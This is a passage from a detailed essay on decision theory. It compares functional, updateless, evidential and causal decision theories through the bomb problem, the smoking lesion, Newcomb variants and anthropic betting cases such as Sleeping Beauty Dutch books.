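Left is better overall if *B* is below about 10²⁶ dollars. People who see a bomb lose $100 if they take Right and burn to death if they take Left, while people who see no bomb lose nothing. As with the transparent boxes, the agents who would take Right on seeing a bomb do better in the first group and tie in the second, but do worse overall when *B* is below that threshold.

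Left-takers do worse among agents who find a bomb, but almost no Left-takers would be in that group. On average, one in 10²⁴ Left-takers would find a bomb, and that many Left-takers would together save about 10²⁶ dollars. If eight billion entered, the chance that any of them would burn would be less than one in a hundred trillion. MacAskill's description, however, places the agent among those who find a bomb from the start.

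One commenter on MacAskill's post suspects that the bomb itself distorts people's judgement. Most people, he thinks, would refuse to press a button that paid them $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. He suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Averaged over everyone who enters, Left-takers then lose 10⁻²¹ dollars and Right-takers lose $100, but among people who see the fine waiting in Left, taking Right is $900 better. The two averages still rank the choices differently, and a horror of fire can't explain why a reader might think that someone who sees the fine should obviously take Right.

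### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. An agent who is certain of the state of the world and of the utility each action would bring should choose the action with the highest utility. He thinks every plausible decision theory must respect this, because choosing between two known results doesn't require a theory of expected utility. The agent in *Bomb* knows where the bomb is, so the principle requires her to take Right, and FDT violates it.

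He anticipates the reply that a good Bayesian is never completely certain of any fact about the world. Some philosophers hold that agents are certain of their evidence, and anyone who disagrees can restate the principle for agents who are nearly certain.

Guaranteed Payoffs ranks acts within the narrowest reference class, people who all know exactly what each act would bring them. Within that class, nobody can do better than an agent who obeys the principle. The principle requires agents to take both boxes when box B is transparent and full. It doesn't apply to the termite letter, because the recipient doesn't know whether she has termites, so an EDT agent who pays and a CDT agent who refuses both comply with it.

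MacAskill also claims that FDT does very poorly by the standard of utility achieved, however one makes that standard precise. This is too strong. The ex ante average is one way to make it precise, and by that measure people who take Left do better than people who take Right unless burning to death is at least as bad for them as losing 10²⁶ dollars.

Several commenters answer him with *Parfit's hitchhiker*, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider equivalent to the transparent boxes. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die counts as a loss of $1,000,000. Once in the city, the agent knows she is safe, and under Guaranteed Payoffs she should keep her money. But if she knows in advance that she will keep it, she can't honestly promise to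 pay. Agents who would pay lose $10,990 on average, while agents who would keep the money lose $990,000. Among agents who reach the city, those who don't pay are $1,000 better off.

Many people who think the hitchhiker should pay also think that an agent who sees two full boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people react differently to the two stories because death in the desert is vivid, or because cheating a rescuer seems immoral. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to presentation deserve little trust. That conclusion equally weakens MacAskill's appeal to how obvious it seems to take Right and the appeal to intuitions about the hitchhiker.

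Demski replies in the comments on MacAskill's post that the principle ignores chances that are part of the problem. Any description of *Bomb* must include either a failure rate, which means that other outcomes were possible, or a perfect predictor, in which case the agent has to consider a logically impossible choice. If MacAskill had mentioned only a box with a bomb and a box that costs $100, FDT agents would take Right like everyone else. EDT and CDT agents treat that version as the same decision problem as *Bomb*, because they know the same things about the boxes when they choose, but FDT agents treat it as a completely different one. In game-tree terms, CDT requires a strategy to be best from each point onwards, even from points that the strategy almost never reaches, while Demski requires only that the whole strategy be best from the start.

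He compares MacAskill's complaint to a gambler's who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and decides the bet was irrational. In the same thread, Vaniver, who works at MIRI, compares it to calling people fools for boarding a plane that crashed.

Both comparisons have the same weakness. The gambler and the passengers chose before the bad news arrived, so it would be unfair to judge their choices by it. The agent in *Bomb* gets the bad news first and can still take Right. She resembles the gambler only if the thing to choose was her policy and her act merely carries it out, which MacAskill denies.

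Vaniver's other example better explains why someone might carry out such a policy. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin, staking $2 to her $1. If the agent loses, she can pay up or back out. If she wins, the predictor pays only if it predicts that she would have paid after losing. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who has lost backs out, because the coin has landed and she would rather keep her dollar. Agents like her never collect when they win, so they average nothing. Agents who would pay average ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50. Vaniver objects that Guaranteed Payoffs stops an agent from cooperating with herself across the different ways the coin could land.

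The bet also reverses a ranking, but for a different reason than the boxes or the bomb. Half the agents of each kind win and half lose, so the procedure doesn't change the mix of kinds. Paying makes the losers $1 worse off and the winners $2 better off. Someone who counts only the losers includes the whole cost of the policy and leaves out everyone who benefits.

Moving from "consider only what lies downstream of your act" to "consider everything your decision affects, including in cases that didn't happen" needs a justification, and Vaniver concedes that the existing one is not as compelling as one would like.

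### Two tests for an agent's beliefs

In *Coherent Care*, Demski looks for part of that justification by asking when a decision problem gives an agent accurate beliefs. Each decision-point on which a problem calls a procedure includes a *subjective state*, made up of the agent's probabilities and utilities at that moment. He thinks it deeply unfair to describe a problem wrongly to an agent and still expect the right answer. The beliefs in a subjective state should therefore be *calibrated*, meaning they match what happens when that procedure goes through the problem. The smoking lesion problem fails this test for CDT agents.

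He proposes two ways of making the idea exact. Write P*ᴅ* for the probabilities of different worlds when procedure *D* goes through the problem. Under *observation calibration*, each call to *D* comes with an observation *o*, and the agent has no other memory of earlier calls. The probability she gives to any event *A* in that call must equal

P*ᴅ*(*A* | *o*)

This is the share of runs with *A* among those in which *o* is true. If *o* is never true, the condition doesn't apply.

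The transparent Newcomb problem meets the condition. The predictor makes her prediction by calling *D* on the observation that box B is full, even in runs where the box will turn out to be empty. The agent in this hypothetical call is certain that the box is full, and may be wrong about the run she is in. But the condition only requires her belief to be correct in runs where the box really is full, and in those runs it is.

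*Subjective-state calibration* treats the hypothetical calls like any others. If *s* is the agent's whole subjective state, the probability she gives to *A* must equal

P*ᴅ*(*A* | *s* occurs in the run)

In every run, the predictor puts the agent into the state of someone who sees a full box. For EDT agents who would take both boxes, the box is full in only 1% of those runs, so an agent in that state can't be certain that the box is full. Demski fixes this by having the agent see what *appears* to be a full box and assign the right probability to its being full. The predictor may then imagine only agents who know they might be imaginary.

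An EDT agent in the repaired problem has no reason to take both boxes. The state she is in occurs in every run, so learning that it has occurred doesn't change her probabilities. If she also treats the simulated choice and the real one as the same choice, she expects $990,010 conditional on leaving the $1,000 and $11,000 conditional on taking it. She therefore leaves it, and EDT agents average as much as UDT agents.

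The other two cases change in the same way, provided the predictor puts the simulated agent into the same state as a real agent who gets the letter or sees the bomb. On Demski's definition, the predictor can't learn what an agent would do by reading the source code, so she has to call the procedure. The EDT agent who gets the letter can no longer conclude that the predictor really sent it, and she refuses to pay. The EDT agent who sees the bomb takes Left if burning costs less than 10²⁶ dollars and if she would care about the real agent even if she were only the simulation. Dai's comments on selfish values imply this second condition.

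This is why Demski says that observation calibration favours UDT and subjective-state calibration favours updateful procedures. Observation calibration allows a predictor to ask what the agent would do after an observation that may never occur, while the agent believes the observation is real. An updateful agent then ignores how her answer affects the prediction. Subjective-state calibration requires her beliefs to include the possibility that she is answering the predictor's question, so she can choose well by acting on those beliefs as usual.

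Observation calibration also makes trouble for plain EDT. If the agent never takes an action, an accurate belief gives it probability zero, and she can't work out its expected utility. Demski considers three remedies:

- She never takes an action to which she gives probability zero. A problem can then force any action on her by giving her the right beliefs, which he regards as a real defect.
- She has a tiny chance of taking each action by mistake.
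- The condition doesn't apply to her beliefs about her own actions.

The EDT average of $11,000 depends on which remedy one adopts. Under the first remedy, an EDT agent who is certain that she would leave the $1,000 does leave it, so her certainty is accurate, and she averages $990,010.

### Whether calibration decides whom to count

Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems. *Superconditioning* represents almost any change of belief as a Bayesian update in a larger space of possibilities, as long as nothing goes from probability zero to a positive probability. This lets one reinterpret essentially every problem that meets the other condition as one that meets observation calibration. Reinterpreting in the opposite direction seems to require limits on what predictors can do, although he says he could come to think the two conditions are equally general.

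Under the second condition, a predictor who imagines a situation and does nothing with the result can change what a real agent in that situation ought to believe. Demski mentions this to illustrate that the condition is the more updateful of the two, but he dislikes it because its definition has to take a position on anthropics, the study of what agents should infer from their own existence and situation. For example, it has to specify how to treat states that occur more than once in a run. Among EDT agents who would take both boxes, the box is full in 1% of runs. But if we count calls instead, a hundred runs contain a hundred simulated sightings of a full box and one real one. Two of these 101 calls belong to the run in which the box is full, so the probability that it is full becomes about 2%.

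Some philosophers would reconcile UDT and EDT by treating UDT as a theory of which policy is best and EDT as a theory of which act is best. In *Coherent Care*, Demski argues that this fails if one accepts observation calibration for its generality and judges procedures by their average performance on a problem. By that standard, leaving the $1,000 is better and UDT is optimal.

The second premise already selects the reference class, since average performance on a problem means the average over all runs. Observation calibration doesn't require that choice. It compares an agent's beliefs only with the runs in which she makes her observation, and an EDT agent who sees a full box satisfies it perfectly. She can reasonably ask why her beliefs should be judged by those runs but her choice by a larger set, most of which her accurate beliefs rule out.

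The argument from generality won't persuade her either. A broader range of problems makes a better test only if the added problems are good tests. Observation calibration adds problems in which predictors ask about observations that may never occur, and in these problems the ranking depends on whom one counts. Someone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs thinks that UDT agents choose badly in them, so she won't treat the agents' high ex ante averages as evidence for UDT.

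Subjective-state calibration rules out the case that MacAskill and Demski disagree about, so it isn't neutral between them. MacAskill's agent is certain that there is a bomb in Left. If the predictor's simulation is in the same subjective state as she is, and she would take Left, the bomb is there in only one run in 10²⁴. Her certainty then violates the calibration condition, and Guaranteed Payoffs no longer applies to her. This gives MacAskill no reason to change his mind about an agent who does know that the bomb is real.

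*Coherent Care* gives another argument that bears more directly on whom to count. Demski thinks of an agent as a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and he holds that good advice shouldn't make those decisions conflict. The decisions of an EDT agent conflict if she would pay to bind herself before seeing the boxes, and then wish she were free to take both. But he allows that some agents may care only about what happens in the real world, and that how a coin lands may partly determine what they care about. Such an agent can refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging without working against herself, since she never wanted money in a world where the coin landed the other way. Demski says he hasn't fully worked out this view. If it is right, the case for averaging over every run depends on whether the agent cares about the runs she now knows she isn't in.

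## When the choice is evidence of something it does not control

An average can also depend on whether one groups agents by their choices or by their assigned procedures. The two groupings can give different results when a choice is only a sign of something already settled, as in the *smoking lesion*, a problem the philosopher Brian Skyrms published in 1980.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is deciding whether to smoke. Smoking doesn't cause cancer in her world, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. She values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000, and she can't observe whether she has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke, since their choice doesn't affect whether they get cancer. EDT agents refrain, because smoking would be evidence that they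 have the lesion. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry, *Smoking Lesion*, attributes refraining only to "naive" EDT.

### Grouping by act and by procedure

Suppose half the population has the lesion, and 90% of carriers and 10% of other people smoke. Leaving aside the value of smoking, a carrier expects 1% of $1,000,000, or $10,000, and anyone else expects $990,000. A thousand people then divide as follows:

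| | Smokers | Refrainers |
|---|---|---|
| With the lesion | 450, averaging $11,000 | 50, averaging $10,000 |
| Without the lesion | 50, averaging $991,000 | 450, averaging $990,000 |
| Average by act | $109,000 | $892,000 |

Refrainers are $783,000 better off overall, although smokers are $1,000 better off in each row, which is another case of Simpson's paradox. Here an agent's choice has no effect on which row she is in, whereas with the transparent boxes her procedure influenced it.

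Now suppose an experimenter takes two thousand people from this population and assigns FDT to half of them at random and EDT to the other half. The FDT agents smoke and the EDT agents refrain. The assignment can't affect who has the lesion, so each group should contain about 500 carriers:

A(FDT) = ½ × $11,000 + ½ × $991,000 = $501,000

A(EDT) = ½ × $10,000 + ½ × $990,000 = $500,000

Grouping by act supports EDT's advice, because $892,000 and $109,000 are the two conditional expectations that an EDT agent compares. Grouping by assigned procedure supports FDT and CDT equally. Only the second grouping shows what would happen to people who followed EDT. Most refrainers in the table never had the lesion and would have been just as healthy if they had smoked. The EDT agents in the experiment expected $892,000 but averaged $500,000.

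In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers come out ahead by the same amount whether one groups people by what they did or assigns them procedures at random before the predictor examines them. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate how this problem differs from the smoking problem with two offers to a CDT agent. She would gladly bind herself to one-box before the prediction, because that would make a full box more likely. She would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, even before any cancer had spread, because that wouldn't improve her chance of survival.

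### When the lesion influences which theory people adopt

The experiment must assign theories to agents at random. Suppose instead that agents pick their own theory, and that 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers pick FDT while the rest pick EDT. The FDT agents then average $109,000 and the EDT agents $892,000, as if we had sorted them by act.

A much weaker influence would still reverse the ranking. Having the lesion costs a person $980,000 on average, so each percentage point of extra carriers lowers a group's average by $9,800. EDT agents have the higher average once the lesion is a little over 0.1 percentage points more common among FDT agents. If the lesion instead attracted people to EDT, FDT agents would average over $1,000 more than EDT agents. No one would have gained by switching from FDT to EDT in either case.

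In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill says that if his daughter might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope she adopted EDT, but if he knew she didn't have it, he would hope she adopted CDT. A commenter objects that she either has the gene from birth or doesn't, and her decision theory can't change that. MacAskill's hope makes sense as a hope for good news if the gene makes people less likely to adopt EDT. But it would be a poor reason to teach her EDT, since the lessons wouldn't protect her from cancer and would lead her to give up the pleasure of smoking.

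### Policies, urges and UDT

A UDT agent faces the same difficulty if she is evidential and regards her choice of policy as evidence of the lesion. With the figures above, she calculates

E(U | policy = refrain) = $892,000

E(U | policy = smoke) = $109,000

She refrains, and when procedures are assigned at random, agents like her average $500,000, $1,000 less than FDT agents. Ignoring observations kept her from paying in response to the termite letter, but it doesn't help here because the correlation is already in her prior. The proof that UDT has the highest average doesn't cover her, because it weights each possible case *s* by *P*(*s*), while she uses the probability of *s* given her policy. If UDT agents use the functional notion of dependence instead, they smoke and tie with FDT agents.

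Ellery Eells's *tickle defence* is another argument that evidential agents would smoke. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a desire to. Once an agent notices that desire, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Suppose 90% of carriers and 10% of others feel an urge to smoke, and smoking is worth $1,000 to everybody. An EDT agent who feels the urge has a 90% chance of having the lesion whatever she does, so smoking is worth $109,000 and refraining $108,000. For an agent who doesn't feel it, smoking is worth $893,000 and refraining $892,000. Both smoke, so EDT agents average $501,000, the same as FDT agents.

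A UDT agent doesn't update on the urge, but she can treat it as an observation and consider policies that respond to it. If the lesion affects only the urge, her choice of policy is not evidence about whether she has the lesion. Under her prior, smoking whether or not she feels the urge is worth $501,000, smoking in only one of those cases is worth $500,500, and never smoking is worth $500,000. She therefore always smokes and ties with FDT agents as well.

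The defence requires that the agent can notice the urge and that the lesion affects her choice only through that urge. In a LessWrong discussion, *The Smoking Lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, one participant asks whether agents can simply check if they enjoy smoking, and the reply is that some versions of the problem allow this and others don't. The discussion also suggests that the problem is ill defined if the lesion affects an agent's reasoning, since she may then be unable to carry out some strategies reliably.

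Eells's version of the defence also leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, which loses far more than smoking gains. An agent who only takes account of her urges can avoid this loss. If the predictor models her whole course of reasoning, her choice is still relevant to the prediction even when she knows her urges, so she can still one-box.

### Can anyone be in this situation?

Demski objects to the smoking lesion problem because CDT agents who know they will smoke can't apply its statistics to themselves. The objection also holds for FDT agents. Half of them have the lesion, but they all smoke, so there are no non-smokers to compare them with.

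An EDT agent who refrains from smoking has the same trouble. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, an earlier post, Demski points out that carriers are supposed to be more likely to smoke, but EDT agents who know the problem aren't inclined to smoke at all. Yudkowsky and Soares largely agree, writing that the EDT agent's probability distribution is wrong because smoking and the lesion would not be correlated in a population of EDT agents. Her beliefs would be accurate only if she were placed among agents who use a different decision procedure, and knew neither this nor her own desires. They call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

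This considerably weakens FDT's $1,000 victory. The EDT agents in the experiment refrain because they apply the general population's statistics to themselves. If they knew that the experimenter had assigned their procedure at random, and that the lesion had no other influence on what they did, they would see that smoking was no evidence of the lesion, so they would smoke and average $501,000. The same correction would lead the evidential UDT agents to smoke too. The problem shouldn't count against EDT by Yudkowsky and Soares's own standard of fairness, which requires accurate beliefs.

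*Smoking Lesion Steelman* tries to repair the example. A factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10, and the others value it at −1. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys all of them, whether or not they smoke. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. Each robot uses its own utility function to calculate what to do, but the part of it that holds beliefs has no access to that function or the calculation, which blocks the tickle defence. Each robot also has a tiny chance of acting at random.

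If EDT smoke-lovers smoked no more often than other robots, smoking would be no evidence that the hunter was coming, and they would want to smoke. If they always smoked, smoking would be strong evidence that the hunter was coming, and they would want to stop. They therefore smoke at a rate between these two. A commenter calculates that, with equal numbers of each kind, smoke-lovers smoke one and a half times as often as the others, though still hardly ever. At that rate 60% of smokers are smoke-lovers, so smoking is worth 10 − 60 = −50 to a smoke-lover, the same as refraining.

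A population of EDT robots therefore averages about −50. CDT smoke-lovers smoke, since the list is already written, and a CDT population averages about −45. FDT robots also smoke if they regard the list as independent of their decision function's output. Demski thinks going updateless would not help EDT, because the correlation would remain even from an earlier position where the agent knew less. No robot in this version has false beliefs, so the EDT robots' loss of 5 relative to CDT is harder to dismiss than their loss of $1,000 in the original.

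Demski admits that the robots are badly designed, and a commenter thinks this explains the whole result. When a smoke-lover considers that it might be an ordinary robot, it still values smoking at 10. If it used an ordinary robot's values in that case, both kinds would do the same calculation and reach the same decision, so smoking would not be evidence of which kind a robot is. All the robots would then smoke, for an average utility of −45.5.

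The same commenter changes the payoffs so that CDT does worse. A smoke-lover now gets 10 from smoking if the hunter will kill it and −90 if not. Other robots get −100 from smoking, and refraining is worth 0 to everyone. A CDT smoke-lover thinks it has an even chance of being killed, so it values smoking at −40 and refrains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only a smoke-lover would smoke, so if it smokes, the hunter will certainly kill it and it will get 10. EDT robots average 5 and CDT robots 0, so hidden preferences can favour either theory, depending on the payoffs. Another commenter thinks CDT still gives the right answer, because the problem as described doesn't tell the robot which kind it is.

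Yudkowsky and Soares describe the *cosmic ray problem*, in which an agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and if it does, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose an EDT agent believes that she almost always takes the $1. She then treats taking the $100 as evidence that a ray has struck, so she expects to lose $900 by taking it. She therefore takes the $1, and her belief is accurate. A population of such agents averages about $1, compared with about $100 for CDT and FDT agents.

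EDT agents who start out believing that they take the $100 are also right, and they average about $100 too. Updateless EDT agents can avoid the bad case if they condition on their policy rather than on the physical act. Rays strike after an agent has settled on a policy, so the policy "take $100" is not evidence of having been hit.

### The predictor who goes by nationality

MacAskill's predictor fills box B for Scots but not for the English, which gives the problem the same structure as the smoking lesion. Suppose half of the agents are Scots, and 90% of Scots and 10% of the English one-box. An EDT agent who doesn't know her nationality values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000, so she one-boxes. If nationality doesn't influence which decision procedure an agent uses, EDT agents average $1,000 less than FDT agents, as before.

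An EDT agent who knows her nationality also two-boxes. If she is Scottish, she is sure of the million and can get another $1,000 by two-boxing. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* makes the same point about the English, who have no chance of the million even if they one-box. Nationality plays the same role as the urge in the tickle defence, so the case separates EDT from FDT only for agents who don't know their nationality or don't use that knowledge.

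MacAskill, however, targets FDT, arguing that most ways of predicting people involve nothing like running their decision algorithm. A predictor might go by nationality or past behaviour, or might paint a box in the agent's favourite colour to tempt her. With the usual sums, one-boxing indicates a higher expected payoff as long as the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. In nearly all such cases, he says, FDT would recommend two-boxing because the choice and the prediction are linked by "mere statistical correlation". Yet the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to motivate FDT, and that appeal never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

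Several commenters reply that two-boxing is right when the predictor bases her prediction on nationality. Vaniver says the right choice depends on whether the predictor uses features the agent can control by deciding to one-box, and that if she doesn't, the agent may as well take the extra $1,000. Demski similarly distinguishes problems in which the choice is evidence about the box from problems in which the prediction depends on the agent's decision function. He sees no reason why Yudkowsky and Soares should want to one-box in both kinds of problem.

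MacAskill is right that FDT loses some of its intuitive support if people favour one-boxing simply because one-boxers are rich. But in the smoking lesion, people who refrain from smoking are rich for the same reason that one-boxers are rich here. Anyone who one-boxes for that reason should also give up smoking, unless they can point to a difference between the two cases.

Unlike nationality, past behaviour may result from an agent's procedure. Suppose the predictor fills the box only for people who one-boxed last time. Agents who follow a one-boxing procedure throughout will then find full boxes, so a comparison that assigns procedures before the first round favours one-boxing in that round. Even CDT agents would one-box if they knew a later predictor would consult the record. In the final round, two-boxing adds $1,000 at no cost.

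Demski thinks even nationality may not be entirely independent of the agent's decision. For example, the agent might be a Scot who two-boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If she imagines that she one-boxes, perhaps she should imagine that the tale's other readers one-box too. That might change the predictor's view of Scots, though a shift of 10% may well be too small to matter. He also grants that FDT seems to two-box more often than one would like, and he treats this as a problem that a future account of its counterfactuals should fix.

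### Predictors and mere regularities

MacAskill next objects that no sharp line separates predictors from mere regularities. Suppose a physical process, *S*, both inclines people to one-box and puts money in their boxes. FDT agents would two-box. Now suppose that *S* fills the boxes by way of another agent, who inspects *S* and puts in the money if it will make someone one-box. MacAskill presumes that FDT agents would now one-box, and he asks why adding an agent to the mechanism should matter. He also imagines a series of cases where *S* gradually becomes more complicated and more like a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one.

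Vaniver doubts the first half of this. In the simplest graph, *S* comes before the decision, whether or not anyone inspects it, so an FDT agent would two-box in both versions. Comparing people by assigned procedure supports his view. If giving people a different procedure doesn't change *S*, it doesn't change who finds a full box, so two-boxers average $1,000 more.

Vaniver disputes the second half, replying that decisions are often discontinuous. For example, a traveller switches hotels abruptly when the price of one rises slowly past the price of another. Demski says the same of expected utility theory in general, and of CDT when an agent is unsure what causes what. Another commenter considers an agent who is uncertain whether she faces a predictor or a lesion. Suppose she gives a probability *p* to facing Newcomb's predictor, and otherwise thinks the contents of the box are independent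 of her decision. One-boxing gains her an expected *p* × $980,000 and costs her $1,000, so she switches to one-boxing when *p* rises past 1 in 980. The two choices have equal expected value at that point, so her expected payoff doesn't jump when her choice changes.

But MacAskill's series changes the process, not the agent's confidence. If subjunctive dependence were all or nothing, one tiny change in the process could take the advantage of one-boxing from −$1,000 to $979,000. The replies about hotels wouldn't explain that jump. They work if dependence comes in degrees, and one can measure a suitable degree in a population. An experimenter could randomly assign some agents to one-box and others to two-box, early enough for any predictor to take account of it. If the one-boxers find a full box more than 0.1 percentage points more often, they have the higher average, whatever kind of process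 fills the boxes. FDT agents rely on a graph instead of this measurement, so they could still two-box and lose money if their graph left out a weak dependence.

MacAskill doubts there are any facts for such a graph to represent. He describes a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign where an ordinary one prints none, and prints none where an ordinary one prints a minus sign. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the sign means "positive" abroad, but different algorithms if it means "negative". A commenter replies that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that each output of one corresponds to exactly one output of the other, and that this is all FDT needs. An agent can treat her "two-box" and a French simulation's "deux boîtes" as the same output.

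MacAskill worries that, on most accounts of computation, any physical process runs many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to mirror FDT's calculation, supposing that FDT gave a different output would mean supposing that the economy was different too. Demski agrees that a successful account must avoid this consequence, which he considers one of the main obstacles to finding one.

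## Averaging when the number of agents varies

In the problems so far, the number of agents who enter doesn't depend on chance or anyone's choices. In other problems, a coin toss or the agents' own decisions can determine how many agents are created. An average over everybody is then ambiguous, because one can weight each agent equally or each world equally.

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one agent, and on tails it creates two identical agents in identical rooms. It then offers every agent a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. The agents know how the machine works, but not how the coin landed, and they can't communicate. Identical agents will make the same choice, so we can look for the highest price at which buying is a good policy.

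If we add up the profits of all the agents in a world, buying at price *x* is worth

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2

which is positive as long as *x* is below 2/3. If we take the average profit within each world instead, buying is worth

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*

which is positive only if *x* is below ½.

The two measures give opposite results for a ticket that costs 60 cents. In a thousand runs, about 500 agents lose 60 cents after heads and 1,000 agents gain 40 cents after tails. Together they make $100, or 6.7 cents each. But the average is −60 cents in 500 worlds and 40 cents in the other 500, so the mean across worlds is −10 cents. The general formula for average utility gives 6.7 cents if every agent has a weight of 1, and −10 cents if each of *n* agents in a world has a weight of 1/*n*.

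UDT doesn't favour either weighting. A UDT agent who values total profit buys at 60 cents, and one who values the average within each world refuses. FDT agents who don't update make the same choices as UDT agents with the same values. If UDT agents who care about totals did better or worse than FDT agents who care about averages, the difference would come from their goals, not their decision procedures.

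### Counting the second agent twice

An agent who updates needs a probability for tails, given that she exists. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) describes two rival rules. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), she keeps the ordinary probability of each world and treats herself as a random pick from the observers in that world who belong to her reference class. Her reference class here is the observers she might have been. Somebody exists whichever way the coin lands, so tails keeps its probability of ½. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), she treats herself as a random pick from all the observers who might exist. Two of the three possible observers are in the tails world, so tails has probability 2/3.

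Philosophers mostly argue about these rules through the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget the first waking. *Halfers* give heads a probability of 1/2, and *thirders* give it 1/3. Armstrong points out that long-run frequencies don't settle the matter, because tails accounts for half of all runs but two thirds of all wakings.

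The price an agent will pay also depends on whether she counts her copy's purchase. A CDT agent doesn't and an EDT agent does, as with a twin's choice in the prisoner's dilemma. For agents who value total profit, the highest acceptable prices are:

| Probability of tails | Counts one purchase (CDT) | Counts both purchases (EDT) |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | ½ | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 |

The EDT agent who gives tails a probability of 2/3 values buying at

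2/3 × 2(1 − *x*) − 1/3 × *x* = 4/3 − 5*x*/3

At a price of 75 cents, she expects to gain about 8 cents. But the policy of buying at that price is worth 1 − 1.125 = −$0.125 per world. She has counted the second agent twice, once in her beliefs and once in the stakes, much as the absent-minded driver did with the second turning. A UDT agent refuses to buy, so it loses nothing.

A bookmaker can make the loss certain if the agent also exists before the toss, as Sleeping Beauty does. He first offers her a bet that wins 63 cents on heads and loses 62 cents on tails, which she accepts. Then he sells her a ticket for 75 cents each time she wakes. On heads she wins 63 cents and loses 75, and on tails she loses 62 cents and makes 25 cents twice, so she loses 12 cents either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. The philosopher Rachael Briggs published one with this structure in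 2010, and *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a LessWrong post, paraphrases it with larger sums.

Briggs also proved that two of the four combinations in the table are safe from Dutch books. Conitzer (2015) explains why in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. A thirder multiplies a world's probability by the number of wakings in it, and an EDT agent multiplies its payoff by the same number. Thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT each multiply once, so both stop buying at 2/3. Halfers who follow CDT never multiply, and Christopher Hitchcock had already found a Dutch book against them.

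An FDT agent makes the same mistake as the EDT agent if she updates in the same way. She assumes that if her function returns "buy", both copies buy, since both run that function. If she has also raised the probability of tails to 2/3, she will pay up to 4/5 of a dollar, and at a price of 75 cents she will lose an average of 12.5 cents per world. If she follows Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, she keeps the prior of ½ and pays at most 2/3 of a dollar, as a UDT agent does.

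Valuing the average within each world doesn't prevent the mistake. An updateful agent who has those values and assigns probability 2/3 to tails will pay up to 2/3, although a policy of paying more than ½ loses money by her own measure.

### Copies who see different things

Conitzer describes a case in which becoming halfers doesn't solve the problem for EDT agents. Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she remembers nothing of Monday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin came up "opposite".

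If the second coin came up "opposite", she gets the offer twice and can gain 18. If it came up "grey", she gets the offer once and can lose 24. A policy of accepting is worth ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3, so a UDT agent refuses.

When Beauty wakes in a white room, three possibilities are equally likely: it is Monday and Tuesday's room is grey, it is Monday and Tuesday's room is black, or it is Tuesday and Monday's room was black. Halfers and thirders should agree on this, because she wakes twice whatever happens. "Opposite" therefore has probability 2/3. An EDT agent reasons that if she accepts in a white room, she would also accept in a black one, since the situations are symmetrical. She therefore values accepting at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, and accepts. A CDT agent counts only the present bet, which is worth 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, and refuses.

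Conitzer traces the EDT agent's mistake to a biased selection of cases. The agent counts bets in black rooms, but only in worlds that also contain a white room. That leaves out the world with a black room on Monday and a grey one on Tuesday, where accepting a bet in the black room loses money.

The number of wakings is constant here, so a varying population isn't necessary for the mistake. It is enough that the number of agents who see a given thing varies. Paul Christiano's calculator case, which *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses, has the same feature. A calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that a certain mathematical statement is true, and the agent had given the statement a probability of ½. Suppose the universe contains many copies of her, each with such a calculator, and she values their total winnings. She can bet that the statement is true, winning $1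 if it is and losing $1,000 if it isn't. An updateful EDT agent gives the statement a probability of 99% and also reckons that 99% of her copies will win if it is true, while only 1% will lose if it is false. Per copy, she values betting at

0.99 × 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01 × $1,000 ≈ $0.88

On the prior, however, the policy is worth ½ × 0.99 × $1 − ½ × 0.01 × $1,000, a loss of about $4.50 per copy.

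*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends such agents. If Beauty can commit herself before the experiment, she will commit to refusing the later bets, so nobody can exploit her. If she can't, she wakes up believing that tails is likely, and the post argues that she has no reason to choose as though she still held her Sunday beliefs. It also objects to choosing beliefs by how well they fit a decision theory. The double counting occurs only in agents who follow EDT and care about their copies, and it would be odd if the probability of tails depended on whether an agent is selfish.

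That objection is reasonable as a point about belief, but it doesn't change the averages. Agents who pay 75 cents lose 12.5 cents per world, however well they justify their probability for tails. Commitment doesn't help the agents in the ticket example either, because none of them exists before the toss.

### Anthropic decision theory

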